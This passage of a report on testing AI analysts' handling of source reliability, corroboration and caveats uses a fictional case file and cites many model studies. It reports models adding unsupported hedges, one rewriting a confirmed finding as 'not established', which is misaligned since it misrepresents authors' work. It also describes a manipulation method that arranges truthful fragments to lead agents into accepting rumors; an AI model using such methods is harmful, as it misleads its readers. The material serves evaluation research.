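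The date of a report can easily outweigh the reliability of its source in a model's choices. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, changing whether the reports described a time before or after a trusted record moved Qwen3.8-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the sources' records had no effect. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), which set written summaries against numerical data in synthetic cases, also found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. The official's report and the reports that conflict with it should therefore each keep the same date in every version.

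A fraction such as four out of eight also doesn't show when the failures happened. A source whose first four reports were right and last four wrong may have lost access, and deserves less trust than one with the opposite history. Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tested something similar in *Developing a Framework to Evaluate Credibility Tracking in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave a model 30 days of forecasts by a fictional weatherman, whose accuracy dropped halfway through in some versions, and asked the model to continue the record.

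Chandrasekaran and colleagues repeated an earlier study with the same model, BLOOM, and the same prompts, running each condition 20 times. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the weatherman's recent accuracy, the average error was 0.36 in the earlier study and 0.44 in theirs. Several of the prompt changes they wanted to study could have had effects smaller than this difference of 0.08, so the experiment is a useful warning about small samples. BLOOM dates from 2022, however, so the results reveal little about current systems.

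### Sources with a stated accuracy of 25% or 0%

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how strongly models respond to a source and compared that with what Bayes' rule requires. They took multiple-choice exam questions with four options and added a hint from a professor, a friend or a dog that a particular option was the answer. They tested small open models, with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, that reasoned before answering.

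The researchers ran each question up to 500 times with the hint and 500 times without it. They picked the suggested option without regard to whether it was correct, then measured how often the model chose it and how much the log odds of that choice shifted. Like Zhang and colleagues, they recorded choices, not stated confidence, but the share of choices over hundreds of runs reveals small shifts that a single choice would not show.

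The professor's hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 47 in Qwen 3.5-2B and by about 31 in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. The dog's hint multiplied them by about 11 and 8, and a friend's hint had about the same effect as the dog's. Both models would pass a test that checked only whether the professor's hint had a larger effect than the dog's, but the dog's hint should have had no effect.

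To get an exact standard, Guo and colleagues replaced these characters with a predictor of stated accuracy. The prompt explained that the predictor was right with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. If the suggested option is correct, the probability that the predictor names it is *r*. If the option is wrong, the predictor has to make a mistake and pick this particular wrong option, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)/3. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so the log odds should shift by

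log(3*r*/(1 − *r*))

A predictor with an accuracy of 25% does no better than chance, so the ratio is 1 and the shift is zero. Below 25%, a hint is evidence against the option it names, and if the predictor is always wrong, the hint rules that option out.

The next table converts the average shifts into factors by which the odds changed. A factor of 1 means no change.

| Stated accuracy | Correct factor | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
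|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |
| 100% | infinite | 82 | 8.2 |

Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt stated that the predictor was never right. Without a hint, each chose that answer 49% of the time. With a hint from the never-right predictor, Qwen chose it 79% of the time and Gemma 73%.

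The stated accuracy did have some effect. Between 5% and 95%, the correct factor grows 361-fold, while Qwen's grew about fourfold and Gemma's by half. Qwen gave nearly every source about the weight that an excellent one deserves, so its response at 95% was almost exactly right. A tester who tried only that accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the model weighs its sources well.

Guo and colleagues also had the professor say that the named option was wrong. Both models then moved away from that option, so they can use negative evidence. They apparently failed to infer that a hint from a source that is always wrong is also negative evidence. An AI analyst often has to make this kind of inference, because a case file lists a source's past errors without stating what they imply about its other claims.

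The models' behavior did resemble Bayes' rule in one respect. The average shift in log odds was about the same whether a model had initially thought the suggested answer unlikely or likely, at least for prior probabilities between 10% and 90%. But the shift varied widely between questions, and where the dog's hint had a large effect, the friend's usually did too, with a correlation of 0.86 in Qwen and 0.89 in Gemma. Some judgments seem easy to sway regardless of the source, which is another reason to use many case files.

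One possible explanation is that training rewarded the models for agreeing with users. Guo and colleagues couldn't check how the models they tested were trained, so they built a small artificial model. They first trained it to answer invented questions with hints from two sources, only one of which was informative. They then rewarded it equally for following either source. Afterwards it followed the uninformative source to a substantial degree, though still less than the informative one. This result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish that it holds for Qwen or Gemma.

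Describing the source as hostile didn't remove the effect either. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the odds of the suggested answer still rose by a factor of about 1.5 in both models. Another version of the prompt presented the professor's hint as part of a web page, labeled the excerpt untrusted, and instructed the model not to rely on the suggested answer. The warning reduced the factor from 39 to 5.6 in Qwen and from 37 to 7.8 in Gemma. A source grade of E is a much milder warning.

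The experiment used exam questions, and it used very small models because each question needed hundreds of runs. A larger model may well do better. Still, the Tarsk file has a counterpart to the 25% predictor, the official who was right four times out of eight. The tester compares the analyst's estimate when the file includes this official's report with its estimate when an unrelated report replaces it. If the estimate is 30% with the unrelated report and 45% with the official's, the analyst gives the official too much weight.

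Comparing good and poor sources can't reveal this error, because an analyst that trusts both too much can still rank them correctly.

### Descriptions of the source

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied who the source was and how good its evidence was in the same experiment. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model then wrote a claim that contradicted its own view, and the researchers presented this claim as coming from one of four sources with one of four kinds of study:

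| Level | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An anonymous Reddit user | A pilot study of 24 people with no control group |
| 2 | A dietitian at a community clinic | A survey of 380 people |
| 3 | A professor of epidemiology at Johns Hopkins University | A ten-year study of 12,400 people |
| 4 | The World Health Organization | A randomized trial with 8,200 people |

All 16 combinations appeared for each claim, so the design can separate the effect of who the source is from the effect of what evidence the source has. An intelligence analyst needs to make the same distinction. A deputy minister who has heard a rumor about Tarsk may provide weaker evidence than a driver who photographed the order, and an analyst that looks only at job titles will trust the minister more.

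The models were GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their judgments hardly changed on clearly false claims, such as that 5G networks damage DNA. They changed more on claims that exaggerate a real effect or state a reasonable view too absolutely. This is sensible for questions about health, but it means that the models relied partly on prior knowledge, which they can't do for an invented weapons plant.

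The study shows less clearly how much the source mattered. Qi and Lerman divide each shift on the seven-point scale by the product of the source's level and the evidence's level. A two-point shift scores 2 if the Reddit user reports the pilot study, and 0.125 if the World Health Organization reports the trial. A model that shifts by the same amount for every source therefore seems most easily persuaded by the weakest ones. On one of the diet claims, for example, Grok-3 shifted two points whether the Reddit user or the World Health Organization reported the pilot study, but it scored 2.00 for the Reddit user and 0.50 for the World Health Organization.

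Another measure avoids this problem. It is the share of comparisons, using only the two weaker kinds of evidence, in which one of the two more authoritative sources produced a larger shift than one of the two less authoritative ones. Averaged over the 12 claims, the share was about 75% for GPT-4o, 46% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40% for Grok-3 and 34% for Llama-3.3-70B. A tie counts the same as a larger shift from the less authoritative source, so a low share can mean that the source made no difference. GPT-4o seems to have been the most responsive to a source's standing, although it was among the models that moved least overall. The direction of some shifts is less certain, because the tables record some changes as persuasion that the appendix describes as "backfire", or a hardening of the original view.

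The models also stated their confidence after each rating. Qi and Lerman compared this confidence with the models' internal probabilities, but they don't report how it changed with the source. Another drawback for testing an AI analyst is that every prompt included the model's earlier rating and its reasons. As the experiments with latitudes showed, a visible earlier answer changes how a model treats what comes next.

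When a test names real sources, the model's existing view of each source can also affect the result. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and asked them to classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable. The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on those it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of these unreliable. All three models were more likely to make this mistake if the outlet leaned right.

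These models are now old, and newer ones may rate sources differently, but they presumably still rate some above others. If the two versions of a case file name two real newspapers, the tester can't know how reliable the model rated each one to begin with. Invented names and plain job descriptions are safer but not entirely neutral, so it helps to try several pairs, such as an engineer and a cleaner, or a deputy minister and a driver.

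Features that make a text look trustworthy to people may have little effect on a model. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models web pages that disagreed about controversial questions. The models of the time were influenced most by how relevant a page was to the question, and largely ignored whether the text cited scientific references or had a neutral tone. A tester who tries to make a source seem less reliable by writing its report in a careless style could therefore see no shift and wrongly conclude that the analyst ignores reliability. It is clearer to state the source's reliability outright.

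### How human analysts use the grades

Human analysts respond to source grades, but not very consistently. In *The Effect of Source Reliability and Information Credibility on Judgments*, Mandel and colleagues showed 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public Admiralty grades, such as A5 or E1, without any accompanying report. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

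Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings given by the analysts and by the public. The number made more difference when the source was reliable. The two groups' ratings followed much the same pattern, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on training. Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the two scales.

Grades are hardest to interpret when the letter and the number conflict. By the code's definitions, E1 information, which independent sources confirm, should be far more likely to be true than A5 information, which other information contradicts. The analysts rated the E1 information as only slightly more accurate, and the public didn't rate it as significantly more accurate. Both groups rated the A5 information as more trustworthy, although the question was about the information, not the source.

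The wording of the question affected which half of the grade influenced answers more. An AI analyst might do the same, responding more to the letter if the instructions ask how trustworthy the reporting is and more to the number if they ask how likely it is to be true. A tester should use the wording the analyst will see in practice.

Participants gave most of their ratings twice, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person was. An earlier study by Mandel and colleagues, with 57 participants, had found that people were less consistent when the letter and the number conflicted. The newer experiments didn't confirm this. In both groups, ratings were most consistent for grades whose letter and number partly conflicted, such as A3. The analysts were least consistent when the letter and the number agreed, as in A1 and E5.

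The disagreement seems to come from the scoring. The earlier score tended to show larger errors for ratings near the middle of the scale, where conflicting grades are often rated. The newer score has a slight bias in the opposite direction, and when the researchers applied it to the earlier data, the partly conflicting grades again scored best. They then compared A5 and E1 with C3, which has a similar average rating but no conflict. People were less consistent about E1 than about C3, but the difference between A5 and C3 could have been due to chance. It remains unclear whether a conflict between the letter and the number makes human judgments less stable.

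The same difficulty arises when a tester compares how much an AI analyst's estimates vary from run to run. Estimates near 50% have more room to vary than estimates near 95%, so a larger spread for a conflicting grade doesn't prove that the conflict confused the analyst. The comparison is fairer if the two versions of the file lead to similar average estimates.

A much older experiment bears more directly on the forced choices in the research on language models. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they read reports that different camps would be attacked, with grades such as A3 and C1, and chose the camp where an attack was more likely. In the other, they gave a probability for each grade. A captain who chose the camp with the A3 report should also have given A3 the higher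 probability. In about a third of cases, the captain instead gave both grades the same probability or put them in the opposite order.

A tester can easily give an AI analyst Samet's two tasks. In some runs, the tester shows the analyst only the good-source or the poor-source version and asks how likely a restart is. In others, the analyst sees two plants, one with each kind of source, and says which is more likely to restart. If the analyst always picks the plant with the better source but gives both plants 60% in its written assessments, it is using source reliability in the comparison but not conveying it to readers.

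## Adding and removing corroboration

A second report that Tarsk will restart may justify a large rise in confidence or none at all, depending on where its information came from. A tester can add four kinds of second report, which look much alike on the page:

| What the tester adds | Example | Mistakes it could expose | Likelihood and analytic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repetition | The official's report appears twice | None | Unchanged |
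| Another messenger | An embassy forwards the official's report | None, if the first copy was accurate | Unchanged |
| A new report with a shared origin | A second officer interviews the same official | The first interviewer's, but not the official's own | Slightly higher |
| An independent observation | A rail clerk sees bookings for steel deliveries to the plant | The official's | Much higher |

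In the basic shared-origin version of the Tarsk file, the rail manager is only another messenger, so the estimate should stay at 63%.

### Partial dependence

A second officer's interview with the same official deserves some weight because the two officers can make mistakes independently. If the first officer misheard the official, the second will probably get it right. But if the official is lying, both reports will be false.

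Suppose each report is right with probability *r*, whether or not a restart is coming, and δ is the correlation between one report being right and the other being right. The likelihood ratio of two reports that agree is the probability that both are right divided by the probability that both are wrong:

(*r*² + δ*r*(1 − *r*)) / ((1 − *r*)² + δ*r*(1 − *r*))

Dependence adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which matters more at the bottom because that number is smaller. For two sources as accurate as the good official (*r* = 0.8) and a prior of 30%, the results are:

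| Correlation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 7.8 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 70% |
| 1 (copies) | 4 | 63% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than two-fifths of the rise that an independent report would justify.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave language models problems in which two sources each made three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated the prior, the reliability of the reports and the degree of dependence between reports from the same source, so each problem had an exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source were equivalent to 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at full dependence.

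Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly all of the 2,976 problems. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that ran without reasoning, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it counted three reports as about 2.9 independent reports when they should have counted as one. GPT-6 Luna, which also ran without reasoning, stayed too close to the prior.

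Case files rarely give a number for how correlated the reports are. When Shao and colleagues described the level of dependence in words instead, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact answer in less than half of the problems, which is unsurprising because that answer depends on the missing numbers. Opus 5.5 still weighted the reports sensibly. At a correlation of 0.3, it counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 reports instead of 1.70.

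The rule "count each source once" is exact only when reports from the same source are fully dependent, so it is unreliable as a general standard for grading analysts. Telling Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to follow it made their answers worse whenever the dependence was partial or absent. When the reports from one source were independent, the two models' typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction improved Haiku 5.5's answers when dependence was strong but made them worse when it was weak. When dependence is partial, it is safer to require only that the estimate fall between the correct values for a copy and for an independent report.

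### One informant and almost 100 reports

The 2002 estimate on Iraq shows how one informant's account can look like a large body of evidence. It stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of reports that Iraq was making them in mobile facilities. Those reports came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball.

A foreign intelligence service interviewed Curveball and passed what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the agency's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. It did not try to check whether he was telling the truth because it considered itself a mere conduit.

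Three other informants, with one report each, seemed to corroborate the mobile facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again that July. Another took back his story in October 2003. Nothing public shows that these informants got their stories from Curveball, so this part of the failure was bad corroboration rather than a shared origin.

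After the invasion, US-led forces captured two trailers that the CIA described as probable mobile weapons plants. When officials showed Curveball photographs of them, he identified parts similar to those he had described. The trailers were new physical evidence, but the same informant supplied this interpretation of them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the war, found no mobile weapons program and concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. The CIA declared Curveball's reporting fabricated in May 2004.

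A tester can imitate the hundred reports by splitting the Tarsk official's account into ten short, numbered reports with the same total content. The estimate and the analytic confidence should be the same as for one long report. If they rise, the AI analyst is counting reports instead of sources.

### Stated origins in forced choices

Zhang and colleagues used four versions to separate repetition, messengers and origins, changing only one thing at each step. In the first, one messenger passes on an observation. In the second, the same messenger passes it on twice. In the third, two messengers pass it on. In the fourth, the two messengers pass on separate observations.

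They also tested independence in their factorial design, which varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. The table gives the change in the models' choices in percentage points. A minus sign means a change in the opposite direction.

| Model | Repetition | Another messenger | Separate origin | Separate origin, factorial design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 | 8.7 |
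| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 55.0 |

In the four-step series, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal pattern, shifting a lot for a separate origin and little for everything else. Claude Opus 4.7 did not, since repetition and another messenger together moved its choices by 27 points, as much as a separate origin did. A tester who compared only the last two versions would have seen it respond appropriately to independence and missed that it responded as strongly to copies.

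A separate origin moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in the series but by only 0.7 in the factorial design. One likely reason is that its choices in the factorial design depended almost entirely on the sources' track records. When track records already determine a forced choice, independence can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. This doesn't explain every model's results, since Claude Opus 4.7 responded twice as strongly in the factorial design as in the series.

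The two formats rank the models differently. In the series, GPT-6 Sol seems more sensitive to independence than Claude Opus 4.7, but in the factorial design it seems to barely respond to independence. Neither format measures a model's general sensitivity to independence. Someone testing an AI analyst should therefore add the independent report to several base files, including one with no track records and one with a poor main source, and ask for a likelihood instead of a choice.

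When asked, all four models traced the messages to the right observations at least 97% of the time, so misunderstanding the prompts doesn't explain the low figures.

### Copies, new wording and different outlets

A case file built from open sources can easily contain copies of the same article. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, syndication or papers with the same owner.

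They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models accepted almost none of the claims without a report, so the reports were practically their only evidence. These are the shares they accepted:

| Evidence | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
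| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Copies swayed Llama 3.2 only when the outlets' names differed, but they had a large effect on phi4 even when they came from a single outlet. These two models are small, and all four are now old, but their differences are useful for designing a test. A tester who adds a copy under a new outlet's name changes both the number of reports and the number of outlets, and needs a version with the same outlet to separate the two effects.

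Adding more copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten copies, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 50%, and Llama 3.2's fell from 71% to 44%. A tester who compared only one report with ten copies would therefore have underestimated the effect of copying on both models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note about the single source. Three copies of one source should be as convincing as one report, which the model accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning. A test that checks only whether confidence falls would pass this response, so the tester also needs the single-report version as a lower limit.

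A yes-or-no answer hides some of the change in confidence. When Metales and colleagues let the models answer "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 89% of the claims when given one report and 41% when given three copies of it. It accepted the rest.

Measuring accuracy can also hide the problem, because an AI analyst could give the same correct answer with one copy of a document or five and still be much more confident with five. The 2026 paper *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* studied systems that fetch documents before answering a question. Up to five duplicates or paraphrases of one document rarely changed accuracy compared with a single copy, and the few significant differences were only about three or four points.

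The effect of a false report may also depend on the model's prior beliefs. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted an outside source's error more often when it matched an answer they already considered plausible. The Tarsk test is therefore worth running both with copies of a report that the plant will restart and with copies of a report that it will stay closed.

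### Claims assembled from fragments

Several true reports from different people do not corroborate a claim if none of them establishes the link between the facts. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,090 rumors from six news events on Twitter. They used GPT-4.1-mini to choose truthful fragments and arrange them into posts that suggested a rumor without stating it as fact.

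In one case, posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages at the windows and a count of 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not establish that everyone in the count was a hostage.

Each of 14 models first read the posts and reported its conclusions and confidence, without knowing which rumor it would be asked about. It then judged whether the posts supported the rumor. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumors overall. For 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model accepted the rumor after reporting confidence of at least 0.8 in at least half of the runs. However, that confidence was in the model's earlier conclusions, so it may not match its confidence in the rumor.

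The arrangement of the fragments mattered a lot. For the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the full procedure led to acceptance in 77% of cases, compared with 27% when a single prompt produced the posts. These fragments were chosen to mislead, so ordinary case files should cause fewer errors.

Acceptance stayed above 50% when five runs of a model decided by majority vote, and also when another model reviewed the five reports. All five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement had a common source. Likewise, if five AI analysts read the same case file, their agreement may show how stable the answer is, but it adds no evidence about Tarsk.

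To test for this, the tester can write three reports: the ministry has ordered a shell plant to restart, the Tarsk manager visited the ministry that day, and a recruiter is looking for metalworkers near Tarsk. In the matched version, the order names Tarsk. Both versions have three reports, but the likelihood and the analytic confidence should be clearly higher in the matched one.

### Withdrawing a report

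The case of the fabricator whose report came back into use in 2002 suggests a way to test the removal of corroboration. The tester starts with reports from two independent sources, then removes the support of the second, the rail manager's, in two ways. One version replaces the rail manager's report with the unrelated report on road repairs. The other keeps the rail manager's report but adds a notice that he or she invented it.

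Both versions should lower the estimate from as much as 87% back to 63%, and analytic confidence should fall too. If the estimate stays high despite the notice, the analyst is still using a report it should ignore. If it falls well below 63%, the analyst is treating the false corroboration as evidence against the official, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note about copies. The notice must state that the rail manager acted alone, because a joint deception would be a good reason to doubt the official too.

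Removing a copy is a useful control. If the file contains the official's report and an embassy's copy of it, deleting the copy should not change the analyst's confidence level or caveats.

### Hiding the shared origin

So far, the Tarsk file has stated how the rail manager learned of the order. Real reports often leave this out, so the analyst has to infer it.

Medical research has a similar problem because one clinical trial can produce several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models a medical claim and evidence from one trial, then added either another paper from that trial or a paper from a separate one. In the main test, the models saw no labels grouping the papers by trial.

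When asked directly, GPT-5.5 identified the paper from the separate trial in all ten attempts for each of three claims. But when it had to combine the evidence in a separate conversation, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts. Three claims are too few to estimate how common the error is, but they show that a model can recognize that two papers share a trial and still count the same trial twice. In two later cases, adding trial identifiers and an instruction to combine evidence by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still counted the separate trial as corroboration.

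Identical mistakes are a good clue to a shared source in the Tarsk file, because independent witnesses often agree on what is true but rarely make the same odd mistake. For example, forged documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Two reports that both gave that weekday and date would probably come from the same documents.

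Suppose there is a 2% chance that an informant gets the plant manager's name wrong in one particular way. The chance that two independent informants both make that mistake is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If one copied the other, the chance is 1 in 50, which is 50 times as high. If the estimated chance of copying was 20% before the shared mistake was found, it should rise to over 90% afterward.

The tester can use this in three matched versions. In each, the official gets the manager's name wrong, and a ministry document elsewhere in the file gives the correct name.

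| Version | Rail manager's report | Expected likelihood of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Same mistake | Has the same wrong name | About 64% |
| Different mistake | Has the right name but the wrong street | Up to 87% |
| Stated origin | Has the same wrong name and cites the official | 63% |

The rail manager makes one mistake in every version, so general carelessness cannot explain a difference between the first two. If the ministry order itself contained the wrong name, two people who had read it separately would both repeat the mistake.

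If a language model produced the rail manager's report by rewording the official's, the copying would be too easy to detect. Metales and colleagues measured the share of names, numbers and quotations in a later article that were missing from an earlier one, and treated a share below 40% as a sign of copying. This test caught 81% to 91% of articles that language models had reworded, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent pairs. But it caught only 17% of the pairs in which people had written from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

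The rail manager's report should therefore have its own style and some true details about trains, along with the inherited mistake. The tester can make the clue easier to find by adding an unusual phrase from the official's report, or harder by leaving only a note that the two men dine together every week. The tester should check that human readers can find the clue before grading the results. The set also needs two independent reports that share a phrase for an innocent reason, such as both quoting the order, to catch an analyst that treats every similarity as copying.

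In separate runs, the tester asks whether the rail manager probably learned of the order from the official. An analyst that answers 85% for the same-mistake version and 63% for the stated-origin version has probably missed the clue. If it identifies the shared origin when asked but still answers 85% in its assessment, it noticed the clue but failed to use it.

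## Telling a boilerplate caveat from a real one

When two independent sources join the official in reporting that Tarsk will restart, an AI analyst should stop warning that its judgment rests on a single source. To check this, the tester measures how often each caveat appears when the evidence gives a reason for it and when it doesn't.

No published test seems to score caveats this way. The method proposed here combines standard statistical tools and still needs a trial on real assessments.

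### Writing down when a caveat applies

The tester runs the analyst on the base file several times and extracts every caveat from the assessments. For each caveat, the tester writes down what must be true of the file for it to apply, then makes a version of the file in which that is false.

| Caveat | Applies if | Edit that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| "This rests on a single source" | Only one source reports that the plant will restart | Two more sources report it from their own information |
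| "The official's past reporting is mixed" | 4 of the official's 8 earlier reports proved correct | 7 of the 8 proved correct |
| "The imagery is old" | The photographs date from last year | The photographs date from last week |
| "No source has been inside the plant" | All the sources work elsewhere | One source is an electrician who works in the main hall |

The conditions need precise wording. The Tarsk file always contains satellite photographs and an interview with the minister, so a literal-minded scorer could argue that the judgment never rests on a single source. The condition in the table therefore counts only sources who report a restart. If two people write the conditions separately, their disagreements will show which caveats are ambiguous.

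A list of caveats taken from the analyst's own assessments will omit any that the analyst never writes. The tester should add any others that the evidence in the file warrants, perhaps by going through the factors in Directive 203, such as a source's access and motives.

A language model can extract the caveats as long as it doesn't know which version of the file produced each assessment, but its mistakes matter. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a model on a similar task by planting sentences in scientific texts. The model flagged 97% of the planted qualifications that had no support in the source material, but also 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations.

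If an extractor found 97% of the single-source caveats and falsely reported the caveat in 6% of the assessments that lacked it, every difference between two versions in how often the caveat appears would shrink to 91% of its true size. A true difference of 90 points would be measured as about 82. An extractor that guessed at random would make every caveat look like boilerplate.

### The caveat response

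The score for each caveat is the difference between two rates:

caveat response = share of runs with the caveat when it applies − share of runs with the caveat when it does not

An ideal caveat has a response of 100 points. A response of zero means the caveat appears equally often in both versions, and a negative response means it appears more often when it is false.

Suppose the tester runs a single-source version and a three-source version of the Tarsk file 20 times each. The caveat "This rests on a single source" appears in 19 of the single-source runs and 18 of the three-source runs. Its response to the change in sources is 95% − 90%, or 5 points.

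Such a caveat is almost useless. A reader who knows these rates and initially thinks one source and three sources are equally likely should raise the chance of a single source from 50% to only 51% after seeing it. The caveat's absence is more informative, since it should lower that chance to 33%, but the analyst left the caveat out of only 3 of the 40 assessments.

The tester should report both rates along with the response, because very different habits can produce the same 5 points:

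| Rate when it applies | Rate when it does not | Response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 90 points | The caveat depends on the evidence |
| 95% | 90% | 5 points | The analyst nearly always writes the caveat |
| 50% | 45% | 5 points | The analyst includes it more or less at random |
| 5% | 0% | 5 points | The analyst hardly ever writes it, even when it should |

Only the row with 95% and 90% shows typical boilerplate. The analyst in the last row has the opposite fault, and an instruction to write fewer caveats would make it worse.

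### Why 20 runs are too few

If a caveat appears in 19 of 20 runs on one version of the evidence and 18 of 20 on the other, the 5-point difference makes it look like boilerplate, but 20 runs of each version don't establish that. An ordinary significance test would find no reliable difference, but with so few runs it would also miss many real differences.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The tester decides in advance on a margin, which is the largest response that would still be too small to matter, and concludes that the caveat is boilerplate only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. A margin of 15 points seems reasonable, though it is a matter of judgment. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% risk of error at each end of the margin. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number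 of runs per version, the normal approximation gives:

response ± 1.645 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

| Runs per version | Single-source runs with the caveat | Three-source runs with the caveat | 90% interval for the response | Within ±15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 18 | −8.6 to 18.6 points | No |
| 200 | 190 | 180 | 0.7 to 9.3 points | Yes |

After 20 runs, the true response could still be 18 points, which is more than the margin allows. After 200 runs with the same rates, the tester can call the caveat boilerplate. The interval from 200 runs also excludes zero, so the number of sources probably does affect the caveat slightly, but too weakly to help a reader.

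In this example, 40 runs would be barely enough, and only if the observed rates were exactly 95% and 90%. They would often differ by more than that by chance. If those are the true rates, the tester needs about 85 runs per version for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. The normal approximation is also rough when a caveat is missing from only one or two runs, so an exact method is better for small samples.

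A placebo edit is useful here too, because a caveat may appear more or less often even when nothing relevant has changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how four models judged who was at fault in everyday conflicts. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, but the models also gave different verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when the text stayed the same.

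### Several files and many caveats

Like the shift in stated confidence, a caveat's response can vary from file to file. Suppose the tester measures the single-source caveat in five case files, with enough runs to make each result nearly exact, and finds responses of 2, 5, 0, 40 and 3 points. The average of 10 is within the margin. But the responses vary so much that the 90% interval for the average over all such files runs from about −6 to 26 points, so the tester can't conclude that the caveat is boilerplate in general. The tester would learn more by reading the file with the 40-point response and finding out what made the analyst count its sources there.

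When many caveats are tested, some may also pass as boilerplate by chance. If 40 caveats all have a true response of exactly 15 points, about two of them will. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied automated searches for patterns in the behavior of AI models. Without a statistical safeguard, 40% to 95% of the patterns the searches reported were false. A standard correction lowered this to about the 10% target, but the searches then found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

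A tester can at least use one set of runs to pick out caveats that look like boilerplate and a fresh set to measure how much they change when the evidence changes. A caveat that looked like boilerplate partly by luck will usually change more in the second set.

### Checking caveats against a single version

A simpler method is to check whether the file supports each caveat. Liao and colleagues did this for scientific writing by asking 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. A model used as an annotator then compared each revised sentence with the original paragraph and counted the qualifications that the original did not support.

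In paragraphs that analyzed results, the human authors wrote 0.04 of these caveats per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. Almost every GPT-6 Astra paragraph had at least one. One rewrite replaced a conclusion that the paper's data confirmed with a statement that the evidence did "not establish" it.

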